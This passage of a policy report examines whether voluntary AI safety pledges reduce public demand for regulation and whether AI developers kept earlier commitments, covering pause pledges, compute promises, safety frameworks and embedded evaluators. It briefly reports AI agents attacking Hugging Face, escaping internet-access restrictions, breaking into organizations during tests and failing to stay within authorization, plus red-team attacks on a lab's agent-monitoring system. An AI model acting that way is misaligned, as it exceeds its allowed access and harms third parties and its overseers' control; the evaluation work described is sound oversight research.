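Researchers ran experiments on voluntary environmental programmes, in which companies promise to limit the harm they do beyond what the law requires. The participants were voters, activists and government officials, all groups that demand environmental rules. Audubon, an American conservation organization, helped reach the activists. Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government regulation.

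The most striking result is that modest programmes dissuaded activists and officials as well as ordinary voters. One might expect a short description of good intentions to win over some voters, who rarely study an industry's promises. But activists have more practice at spotting empty promises, and officials know what the alternative law would look like.

The effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined. A plausible reason is that if three large polluters stay out, anyone can see whom a law would catch, but if all of them join, a law seems to add less. Kolcava (2022) argues in *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation* that the cheapest arrangement for an industry is a shallow promise that every company makes, because no company gains an advantage over the others and all of them share the protection from political pressure.

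By this standard, the White House accord falls well short of ideal because Microsoft and Amazon did not join. People who know this should find the accord less reassuring than an industry-wide pledge, but most people will not know who signed. If the environmental result carries over to AI, Zuckerberg's claim that "every major American lab" had joined could affect the politics as much as anything in the accord's text.

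A company's actions might also affect support for a law in the opposite direction. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (2019), a pair of studies in the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies*, examined how corporate practices such as cage-free eggs and sustainable forestry relate to later public support for laws requiring them. One of its hypotheses is that support falls because people think the private sector is already managing the problem. But once large supermarkets sell only cage-free eggs, it also becomes harder to claim that a law would make eggs unaffordable. Similarly, if six AI developers hire outside auditors and keep releasing models, a seventh can't easily argue that audits are impossible.

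This second effect depends on companies doing something that others can see. A shopper can check the egg box, and a legislator can visit the farm. A promise to build internal controls later provides no such evidence, though it may calm people straight away. A pledge could therefore weaken support for a law most in its early months.

### What happens when critics call the promise empty

If pledges calm people, critics might undo the effect by showing how little the pledges contain. Kolcava tested this in Switzerland with 2,112 people of voting age between 25 November and 10 December 2019. Half of the experiment was about retailers and plastic packaging, and the other half was about car importers and their cars' greenhouse gas emissions.

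Everyone first read an introduction to the issue, which warned that extensive government measures could be costly for consumers. A control group then read a neutral text about parliamentary procedure, while other participants read about the relevant industry's voluntary efforts. The retailers, for example, were promising that by the end of 2020 they would cut plastic packaging by at least 12,000 tonnes, almost 5% of Swiss households' plastic waste. For each industry, another group read the same text followed by an accusation of greenwashing, or making a company look greener than it is.

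The accusation damaged the companies' standing. People who read it expected less from voluntary measures and were less likely to believe that profits and environmental protection went together, but their views on policy moved only modestly. Kolcava concludes that short-term shifts in public opinion are unlikely to restrain companies and that organized pressure, such as petitions and campaigns, remains important.

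One explanation he offers is that many people already had firm opinions. Swiss voters had been debating plastic waste for some time, and those who already wanted a law had little room to increase their support after reading about greenwashing. People on the political right, whose earlier positions were most at odds with the accusation, were more likely to increase their support for policy in response.

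This is consistent with the American experiments. Malhotra and colleagues studied whether a promise lowers demand for law, and Kolcava studied whether criticizing the promise raises that demand. If both results hold for AI, critics are at a disadvantage. Weatherall may persuade readers that the accord is "deeply unimpressive" without making them press their representatives any harder for a law. But combining the two results is speculative, because they come from different countries and concern different promises.

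### How distrust and reassurance can both be real

It may seem odd that people who distrust companies should relax when those companies promise to behave. Kolcava uses a simple model that helps to explain it. In his notation, the public's demand for one more unit of government regulation is

R = R(P(L), M(L)).

In this model, people demand less regulation when companies already seem to be doing more voluntarily, for two reasons. They expect further regulation to do less good, because there seems to be less left for a law to fix. They also expect further action to cost more, because the companies seem to have done the easy things already.

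Distrust keeps L low because people discount what companies claim, but a pledge can still have an effect by raising L slightly. Suppose a voter rates AI companies' safety efforts at 1 out of 10, then raises her rating to 2 after hearing about outside auditors. She still distrusts the companies, and Quinnipiac would still count her among the 74%, but she is slightly less convinced that Congress must act this year.

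The same thing can happen across a whole population. Suppose 86 people in 100 want compulsory standards, as in the Quinnipiac poll, and a pledge persuades six of them that a law can wait. Eighty still want the standards, and 74 may still distrust the executives. A newspaper would give polls taken before and after the pledge the same headline. But those six people could matter in a close legislative fight, particularly if they would otherwise have called their representative.

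The pledge may weaken pressure for a law just by lowering the priority people give it, even if they still want one. Navigator found that 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI, but only 21% put AI among the five issues the president and Congress should focus on, compared with 61% for inflation and the cost of living. A legislator who sees that most voters want AI rules but few consider them a top priority has an easy excuse for delay if the industry appears to be dealing with the matter.

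Some evidence suggests that people's demands about AI soften when they see a milder option. The AI Policy Institute found that 57% of voters supported banning local data centres, but only 38% did when safety standards were offered as an alternative. Just 6% wanted data centres with no AI rules. The result shows that support for a harsh measure can partly reflect the lack of a better option, but a company's promise might not have the same effect as safety standards.

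The environmental results may not apply to AI, because attitudes may already have hardened. Almost half of Quinnipiac's sample said they had no trust at all in AI executives. People who feel that way may give the executives' promises no weight, which would leave L unchanged. Quinnipiac also describes the share who expect more harm than good from AI as little changed since March, despite a summer of hacking incidents. If those incidents did not change people's minds, voluntary commitments may not either.

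No published study appears to have shown people an AI safety pledge and measured whether they still wanted a law. An experiment could settle much of this, and the Swiss design would be easy to adapt. One group would read something neutral, a second the accord's main promises, and a third those promises followed by the criticism that nobody can enforce them. The researchers could also tell some readers that six companies had signed and others that the whole industry had. They would then ask everyone how much they supported a compulsory audit law and how high a priority it should be. It would be worth including congressional staff, because Malhotra and colleagues found the effect among officials as well as voters.

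### Polls before and after the White House accord

Without such an experiment, the only evidence about the accord's effect on opinion comes from polls taken before and after 29 September 2026. One subject they allow us to compare is the pace of AI development. The Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% gave that answer in a survey from 17 to 23 February, while 19% said the pace was about right. On 8 October, Bull's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) put the share who thought so at 64%, citing the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research.

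The two numbers are almost identical, but they come from different pollsters, more than seven months apart. Concern could have risen during the summer's alarm and fallen back after the signing, or it could have stayed flat throughout. AP-NORC published its poll only nine days after the accord, so many of the people it interviewed may not have heard of it. Someone could also welcome the accord and still think AI is developing too fast, because the accord contains no promise to slow down.

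Navigator's figures are easier to compare because they come from the same pollster. Support for more regulation rose from 60% in December 2025 to 66% in October 2026, and only 12% wanted less. Majorities of Democrats (74%), Republicans (61%) and independents (56%) wanted more, as did 62% of frequent AI users. These figures show no sign that the accord satisfied people. But the attack on Hugging Face, Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and Amodei's call to slow down also happened between the two polls, and any of them could have raised support for regulation.

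The shortest interval is in Navigator's question about political priorities. The share of Americans who put AI among their top five issues was 7% in December 2025, 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in early October. It rose by about five points in the month before the accord and by another five in the month that included it. Any calming effect from the signing was too small to stop the rise, but it may have slowed it, since nobody knows what the October figure would have been if the six executives had not signed.

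## Have AI developers kept their earlier promises?

The public's distrust of AI companies would be easier to judge if people agreed on what counts as a broken promise. Suppose a company has promised to test every new model, before release, for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. If it releases a model without the test, that is a breach. If it first narrows the promise to its most powerful models, then releases a smaller one untested, that is a revision. If it releases a model and publishes nothing about testing, outsiders can't tell whether it kept its promise.

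Proving that a company broke a promise is hard, because a critic needs both the wording in force at the time and evidence of what the company did. Revisions are easier to spot because companies usually publish the new text. Google did so in February 2025, when it dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons. A company's silence doesn't prove that it kept or broke a promise, but it is grounds for suspicion if the company could easily show that it had complied.

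Revising a promise can be as bad for safety as breaking it. In the example, the developer releases the smaller model untested either way. But if it revises the promise openly, customers, staff and governments have a chance to object before the release.

### Scores for the 2023 White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough check of the 2023 promises. It divides the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from their wording and scores all 16 signatories on each one.

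They counted only what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, such as technical reports, policies and blog posts, and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analyses. A company got one point for each indicator if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, and zero if they didn't.

Two of the researchers scored every company separately, and the whole group settled their disagreements. The two had agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions, or about 76%, though two people giving out points at random would have agreed about half the time. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the commitments. Voters are unlikely to be able to tell whether a company has kept a promise if two researchers with the same documents often can't agree.

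One indicator covers the dangers listed in the first commitment, on red-teaming. To get the point, a company had to show that it tested for all of them, including self-replication and what a model can do with tools. Amazon had described red-teaming for safety, security, privacy, veracity and fairness, but it got zero because the scorers found no evidence that it had tested for self-replication or tool use. Anthropic got the point, although the scorers' note mentions only national security, weapons, and trust and safety. The point may be fair, because the scorers credit Anthropic's tests for autonomous replication under a different indicator, but this case shows that even yes-or-no scores depend heavily on judgement.

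Companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%), and Apple scored lowest, with four (13%). Apple signed in July 2024, so it had about five months to publish anything before the cut-off, while the others had at least 15. Average scores varied widely across the eight commitments.

| Commitment | Average score | A detail behind the average |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated content | 92% | Companies with no audio or image models got full marks automatically |
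| Public reporting | 64% | All 16 described what their models can do, but only five published results of adversarial tests |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they empower their trust and safety teams |
| Sharing information | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing with the government |
| Red-teaming | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for covering all the listed dangers |
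| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company got the point for helping citizens understand AI |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% | Most companies scored zero |

Wang and colleagues give two average scores for the promise on model weights, because their summary and their detailed tables score Palantir differently. The summary gives Palantir and ten other companies zero, for an average of 17%. The tables give Palantir full marks, which raises the average to 23%. Either way, most signatories had published nothing that satisfied the scorers on this promise, one of the most important in the text.

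A score of zero doesn't prove that a company broke a commitment, however. Only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, required companies to tell the public what they were doing. A company could protect its model weights without saying so publicly and still score zero for protecting them. It might have a good reason to say nothing, since a detailed account of its defences would help a thief. Anthropic might restrict access to its weights, but it didn't get the point for doing so because its policy described tools for managing access without specifying that they covered the weights. Still, some disclosure is clearly possible, because at least one company satisfied each of the three indicators on weights.

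A zero for public reporting is closer to evidence of a breach, because the company promised to publish that information. Amazon, for instance, described how it red-teamed its Nova models but not the results. However, the July 2023 text that Amazon signed is unclear about which models it covers, so Nova, released in December 2024, may have been exempt. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring each company's flagship model, whether or not the commitments strictly covered it.

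The scores can also overstate companies' compliance. Anthropic made no models that generate audio or images, so it automatically got all four points for marking such content. Without those four indicators, its score would fall from 80% to 77%. The researchers also gave points for useful steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its work with child-protection organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

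A high score also doesn't mean that the pledge changed what a company did. The researchers searched for actions since the beginning of 2023, six months before the first companies signed, so a company could earn points for things it was already doing. Every company described its models' capabilities, for example, which companies do anyway to sell their products. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that joined in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. Measuring the effect of signing would require scores from before July 2023 or a comparison with similar companies that never signed.

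One proposed remedy for the lack of evidence is for companies to publish a report six months after making a commitment, listing what they have done about each part and whether they would have done it anyway. Anthropic already had a web page matching its promises to its actions, which suggests that such a report would take little work.

### Who met the Seoul deadline?

One of the Seoul commitments of May 2024 is easier to check because it had a deadline. Each company was to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. Of the 16 original signatories, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the South Korean company Naver had frameworks well before then. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, published theirs in the last days before the summit or as it opened.

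xAI put out a draft on 10 February and promised a revised version within three months, but finalized it only in August. Whether that met the deadline depends on whether a draft counts, and the Seoul text doesn't settle this. Mistral and Zhipu missed it, and IBM, Inflection, Samsung and the Technology Innovation Institute appear to have missed it too.

More than a year later, the Future of Life Institute found that Zhipu, by then renamed Z.ai, still had no published framework, and the institute advised Mistral to publish a full one. Z.ai's failure, which no one had the power to penalise, is among the clearest breaches of a voluntary AI commitment, because the company had promised to publish a specific document by a specific date and anyone could check online that it hadn't.

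A developer can meet the deadline by publishing a framework without keeping the rest of the commitment, such as saying in advance what it will do if a model reaches a dangerous threshold. xAI has published a framework, but the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no procedure at the company linking a crossed threshold to a decision about releasing the model. If they are right, the framework lacks one of its most important parts.

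The Future of Life Institute's index is the most recent independent assessment to cover the main developers, with evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven reviewers graded nine companies. For safety frameworks, Anthropic got a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D, while DeepSeek and Mistral each got an F. Z.ai has no framework but still got a D-, which the institute attributes largely to the Chinese regulations that apply to the company.

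These grades measure how good a company's practices are, so they are a poor guide to whether it has kept its promises. DeepSeek never signed the Seoul commitments, so it can't have broken them. A signatory could also follow a weak framework fully and still deserve a bad grade. The reviewers' views matter too. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic risk, and that its panel includes several researchers and advocates with similar concerns. Mistral told Axios that the index penalizes companies that release their model weights and leave customers to add their own controls. This objection is about what counts as good practice, and it doesn't explain why Mistral was late with a document it had agreed to publish.

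The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models approached a danger threshold, and that some had made a pause depend on what competitors do. The reviewers accused them of moving the goalposts. Under this report's definitions, these changes are revisions, and Anthropic's attracted the most attention.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

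Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 committed the company to pausing training of more powerful models if its safeguards couldn't keep up. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

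Anthropic's main reason was that stopping alone would do little good if its competitors carried on, and might let the least careful developers set the pace of AI development. It also argued that no company could achieve some of the strongest safeguards without help from governments or the rest of the industry. It replaced the old pledge with regular public reports on its models' risks and a public list of safety goals.

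The argument about competitors has some force. If five companies are about to build equally dangerous models and one stops, the other four models still get built. But Anthropic also had competitors in 2023, when it made the promise, and people who relied on it had assumed that Anthropic would keep it even when doing so hurt the company. A pledge to pause only when comfortably ahead will rarely apply in a close race, which is when a company has the most reason to neglect safety.

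Anthropic made the change openly and dated it, so it is a revision of the company's own policy. Its effect on the Seoul commitments is less clear. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all promised in Seoul to abandon any model that no safeguard could make acceptable, with no exception for a company whose rivals are close behind. The text allows revisions, so a signatory could raise its risk threshold and stay within the wording. But if a signatory kept its threshold, found that its model had crossed it with no adequate safeguard, and carried on because of a competitor, that would be hard to call anything but a breach.

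### OpenAI's fifth of its computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people, a problem it called superintelligence alignment. It said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to the work over the next four years. This was a large and unusually specific promise for researchers who need thousands of expensive chips to run experiments.

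Less than a year later, OpenAI disbanded the team. Jan Leike, one of its two leaders, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything near 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests for more chips.

Altman agreed with Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do on safety. In August 2024, after American senators asked about the pledge, he wrote that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the company.

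This later statement covers more computing power than the original promise but lets OpenAI spend it on a wider range of work. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023 and used 1,000 over the following four years. The original promise would require 20 units, or 2% of the total, for alignment research. Altman's version would require 200, but OpenAI could spend them on any work it regarded as safety, which might include filtering harmful requests to ChatGPT. OpenAI could therefore put far more computing power into what it calls safety than it first promised and still neglect alignment research.

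The accounts from inside the team are strong evidence that it didn't get what its members had expected. They don't quite prove that OpenAI broke its promise, because the four years run until July 2027 and OpenAI could in principle have spent the computing power later or through other teams. Outsiders can't check the promise unless OpenAI publishes how much computing power it had secured in July 2023 and how much has since gone to alignment research.

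### Google's late safety report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, to the public on 25 March 2025. It published no report on the model's safety until 16 April, when it released a short one.

In August 2025, TIME reported that 60 British parliamentarians had signed an open letter, organized by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of violating the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments and that Gemini 2.5 had gone through rigorous safety checks, including some by outside testers. Google had earlier described the March version of the model as experimental and said it would publish a report when the model became generally available.

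Google's defence depends on what counts as a release. A company may call a product "experimental" because it is unfinished and could change, but people worried about misuse care that the public could already use it. The parliamentarians had the stronger argument, since a report on whether a model is fit to release is most useful before people have it. But neither the Seoul text nor the 2023 commitments set a deadline for publishing the report after a release, so Google could delay it without clearly breaking a rule.

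One sentence requiring a safety report by the day the public gets access would have prevented the dispute.

### Pauses and withheld releases in 2026

Companies have also accepted delays that no law required. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, the highest in its safety framework. For a model at that level, the framework requires safeguards during development as well as at release. According to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026), OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. The pause is the best example from 2026 of a company apparently keeping a promise that had become inconvenient.

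Other pauses are harder to connect to a promise. Later in August, after learning that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). In September it paused more training after another agent got past restrictions on internet access. It then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its authorization (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The incidents and test results gave OpenAI strong reasons to make these decisions even without a promise.

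In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic reported that its models had broken into three organizations during badly configured tests. It said it responded by halting external cyber evaluations and pausing some of its riskier training for several weeks. It had removed its pledge to pause six months earlier. A company can evidently pause without having promised to, and the old pledge covered models whose dangers outgrew their safeguards, not faulty test environments.

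These pauses are evidence that developers will sometimes slow down for safety. But most lasted only weeks, and they affected particular models or types of training. They are weaker evidence of whether a company would stop for a year because its next model was too dangerous to build.

### The promise to admit outside evaluators

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside teams work inside their companies, which could make their other promises easier to check. Anthropic's Amodei wanted developers to give these teams "employee-like access" so that outsiders could "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments" (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). Altman said OpenAI would do the same. People in the field call these teams embedded evaluators because they spend weeks or months inside the company instead of testing a finished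 model from outside.

Anthropic acted first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving this access to a team from METR. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the six team members have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Many employees can't see the first two either, but being unable to see the architecture is a real gap for anyone studying how a model works.

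Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. If METR had been more desperate for access, the same pledge might have led to much weaker terms.

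Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. The concern with Accenture, a consulting company, is its business with Anthropic. Anthropic says that evaluators should be independent and hold no equity in the company they assess, but Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluation and that the two already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody with significant other business at a lab should evaluate it. Accenture may evaluate Anthropic honestly, but it has more to lose from an unwelcome finding than METR does.

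OpenAI announced its embedded assessment programme on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organizations, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will do. Two of the four have also published their own terms, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

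| Evaluator at OpenAI | Task | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models try to undermine their developers' controls, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, two published reports |
| Transluce | Look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception | Six weeks on site |
| METR | Assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | Two separate assessments |
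| Goodfire | Examine the inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish findings |

OpenAI is providing unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems for this serious work, but most people would not call this employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation.

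Apollo also faces limits on publishing what employees tell it. It can publish information from such a conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to terms quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If an engineer told Apollo that her team skipped a test to meet a deadline, Apollo couldn't publish this without OpenAI's confirmation or another record of it. Apollo could say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions. That would give readers some information, but they would still have to guess what the engineer said.

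Firings at OpenAI, even if justified, may also make other employees hesitate to talk to evaluators at all. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that OpenAI had fired three employees in the weeks before the programme began, and that two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information.

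OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. The company presents the programme as part of its commitments under the White House accord. Mowshowitz accepts that it may well satisfy the accord, which asks only for an independent auditor or evaluator, and he praises the choice of organizations. But he argues that it falls short of Altman's pledge, which he notes OpenAI's announcement didn't mention. He worries that the company is quietly replacing a strong promise with a weaker one.

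That worry is reasonable, but it is too early to call this a breach. OpenAI describes the programme as a first phase, and if the company gives evaluators wider access next year, Altman will have kept his word late. If OpenAI never widens access and treats the accord as the only promise it has to keep, it will have revised the pledge without saying so. Anthropic has come much closer to doing what it said, at least with METR.

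Even narrow access can produce useful findings that add to the companies' own accounts. In October, before OpenAI's programme began, METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, attacked the system and found several new weaknesses. Since mid-October, METR has also published two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report. One covers the use of AI to speed up AI research, which NPR said had worried people in the field.

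Full access would not guarantee a reliable answer either. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is hard to learn much from a test beyond the specific setting in which evaluators ran it. An evaluator can more easily confirm that a company ran the tests it promised than that the model is safe. That confirmation would still be a much better way to judge whether companies keep their word than searching their websites.

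## Why would a company keep a promise that nobody enforces?

A company has a reason to keep an unenforced promise if breaking it would hurt the company more than keeping it. Customers, staff, rivals and legislators can all harm a company that breaks its promise, without going to court. Some companies also keep promises because their leaders believe in them, or because they promised only what they already planned to do. But a list of signatories doesn't show which companies have such reasons and which signed for the publicity.

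### What a free signature tells an observer

Economists call a statement cheap talk if making it has no direct consequences for the speaker, whether it is true or false. Cheap talk can still be informative. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of Sally, who is applying for a job at a company, Rayco, that doesn't know how able she is. If a demanding job would overwhelm her when her ability is low and an easy job would bore her when it is high, she has no reason to lie, and Rayco can believe her. But if the demanding job pays better and Rayco can't easily monitor her work, she will claim high ability either way, and Rayco will learn nothing.

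AI developers are mostly in the second position. Careful and careless developers both want customers and legislators to think they are careful.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how little a free signature then tells an observer:

odds after = odds before × (share of sincere companies that sign ÷ share of insincere companies that sign)

Suppose there are 200 companies, and half of them mean what they promise. Of the 100 sincere companies, 95 sign, and so do 90 of the 100 insincere ones. About 51% of the 185 signatories are sincere, so an observer who started at 50% learns almost nothing from a signature. Abstention is more informative because it is rarer. Only 15 companies abstain and five of them are sincere, so the observer's belief that an abstaining company is sincere falls to about 33%.

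A costly signal is an act that gives evidence of a company's intention because a company without that intention would find it too expensive. If 80 of the sincere companies take a costly step and only 20 of the insincere ones do, an observer who sees a company take it should be 80% confident that the company is sincere. The table adds a second observer, who starts with the distrust that most Americans report.

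| What the observer sees | Sincere companies that do this | Insincere companies that do this | Belief in sincerity, starting at 50% | Belief in sincerity, starting at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs a free pledge | 95% | 90% | 51% | 21% |
| Abstains | 5% | 10% | 33% | 11% |
| Takes the costly step | 80% | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Doesn't take the costly step | 20% | 80% | 20% | 6% |

These percentages are invented, and the result for abstention is the least reliable. If some careful companies refuse to sign because they think the text is too weak, abstaining could even be a good sign.

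An expensive step can reveal little about a company's sincerity unless it is much harder on an insincere company. A $10 million donation to safety research costs a careless developer as much as a careful one. Giving METR's staff desks and employee-level access is a better signal, because it mostly inconveniences a careful developer but risks exposing a careless one. A law can also weaken a signal. If companies expect a statute to require outside auditors, perhaps 75 of the 100 insincere companies will hire one early, so hiring one would raise the belief that a company is sincere from 50% to only about 52%.

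Farrell and Rabin also give a partial defence of vague promises. Suppose Sally wants to exaggerate her ability a little. Rayco can't trust an exact figure from her, but it may be able to trust a broad category, because claiming the next category up would get her a job she can't do. Similarly, a developer's statement that a model is in a "high" or "low" risk category may be more believable than a precise probability of disaster. This only works if a large exaggeration would hurt the developer too, for example because a big customer would rely on the claim and suffer for it.

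In game theory, cheap talk is unverifiable, but anyone can check whether a company published a document by the date it promised. Farrell and Rabin also note that people seem to lie less than the theory suggests. A signature may therefore be a little more credible than the calculation implies, particularly when the promise has a deadline.

### An experiment on choosing to be checked

Accepting an outside check should help separate honest companies from dishonest ones, because an honest company has less to fear from it. *License to Cheat* (Gino, Krupka and Weber, 2012) studied this choice in a laboratory experiment with 276 people at Carnegie Mellon University. Participants had four minutes to search 20 grids of numbers for pairs that added up to 10, and then reported how many grids they had solved. The researchers matched participants at random in twos and paid $6 to the one with the higher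 score and $3 to the other, so exaggerating could take money from another participant.

Thirty people had to let the experimenter check their answers, and another 30 reported scores that nobody would check. The remaining 216 chose before they started whether to have their answers checked.

| Group | Average reported score, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Everyone checked | 5.40 |
| Nobody checked | 9.07 |
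| Free to choose | 12.20 |
| Free to choose, and chose a check | 8.43 |
| Free to choose, and refused a check | 14.94 |

People who could choose whether to be checked reported higher scores on average than people whom nobody could check, even though 42% of those with a choice volunteered for a check. This was partly because people who were good at the puzzle tended to choose the check. But if the choice had only sorted honest people from cheats, the average for everyone who had a choice should have been about the same as in the unchecked group. Gino and colleagues conclude that refusing a check gave people a "license to cheat", so they lied more than people who had never had to choose.

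The size of that effect is uncertain because the researchers couldn't see the true scores of anyone who refused. They estimated those scores from gender, the only characteristic that reliably predicted performance among the 30 people with compulsory checks. Gender explained only 18% of the variation.

People behaved better when their choices were public. When participants had to show their choice by raising a coloured card, 53% chose a check, compared with 32% of those who chose privately. People who refused publicly also reported lower scores (13.2) than those who refused privately (16.1). When participants chose publicly one after another, 80% of the later ones accepted a check if the first person had accepted, and 32% did if the first person had refused. That last comparison comes from just nine groups of six.

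Gino's record also raises a question about the data. According to GBH News' *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties* (2025), Harvard dismissed her after concluding that she had manipulated data in at least four studies, which she denies. Krupka defended this experiment on Many Co-Authors (2023), a website where Gino's collaborators explain where their data came from. She wrote that she attended every session at Carnegie Mellon, entered the data herself and analysed them with Weber, so nobody had an opportunity to manipulate them. Her account is reassuring, though the website lists the data as not publicly posted.

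The experimenter's check was also perfect, so anyone who accepted it could no longer cheat. A developer that hires an auditor can still limit what the auditor sees, so hiring one is weaker evidence of honesty than accepting the check was in the experiment. The finding about publicity probably applies better to developers. A government that wants developers to accept evaluators could ask each one to say yes or no in public, starting with the one most likely to agree.

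### When keeping a promise pays

A company that signed cynically may still keep its word if a breach would be expensive enough. In the simplest version, it keeps the promise if

C < p × L

where C is the cost of keeping the promise, p is the chance of being caught breaking it and L is the loss if caught.

Suppose a developer has promised to delay any model that fails a safety test, and the delay would cost it $500 million. If the public found out that it had released the model anyway, it would lose $1 billion in cancelled contracts. Keeping the promise is less expensive, on average, if the chance of being caught is above 50%. At 80%, for example, the expected loss from a breach is $800 million, but at 30% it is only $300 million, which is less than the cost of the delay.

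Verification raises p, the chance that a breach is detected, and enforcement raises L, the company's loss if it is caught. Either does little without the other. Anyone could see that Z.ai had missed the Seoul deadline, so p was effectively 100%, but the company suffered no obvious loss. Conversely, even a ruinous penalty won't deter a company that is sure nobody will discover its breach.

The formula also leaves out a third option. A company can often revise its promise instead of keeping or breaking it, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. If an open revision costs only $100 million in bad publicity, the developer in the example will prefer it to a $500 million delay, even if a breach would have an 80% chance of being caught. A voluntary promise therefore needs some protection against being rewritten whenever it becomes inconvenient, such as a notice period long enough that a company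 can't change the rule for a model it is about to release.

The formula can make companies look less trustworthy than they are, because it leaves out leaders' convictions, company habits and the staff. Leaders who think a model would hurt people will not see the whole delay as a loss. And once a company's release procedure includes a test, skipping it requires somebody to make that decision and take responsibility for it.

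Employees often know about a breach before any outsider does. Suppose researchers worth $300 million to the developer would resign over it. The company would lose them whether or not the press found out, so even with a 30% chance of public exposure, the expected loss rises to $600 million and keeping the promise becomes the more profitable choice. A company with scarce, principled staff therefore has a stronger reason to keep its word than one whose staff are easy to replace or don't care.

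In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) often treat companies as if they cared only about profit. They use this as a kind of worst case, though they don't find it plausible, and they warn that treating companies this way can be self-fulfilling. A developer that expects no credit for good intentions has less reason to act on them.

In other respects the formula overstates a company's incentive to wait. A company that may run out of money this year won't worry much about losing a billion dollars next year. Askell and colleagues add that a company can't pay more than it has, so it may give too little weight to a catastrophe whose damage would exceed its assets. The formula also assumes that managers estimate the risks correctly, but a company convinced that its model is safe may see no reason to wait.

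### When a rival might not hold back

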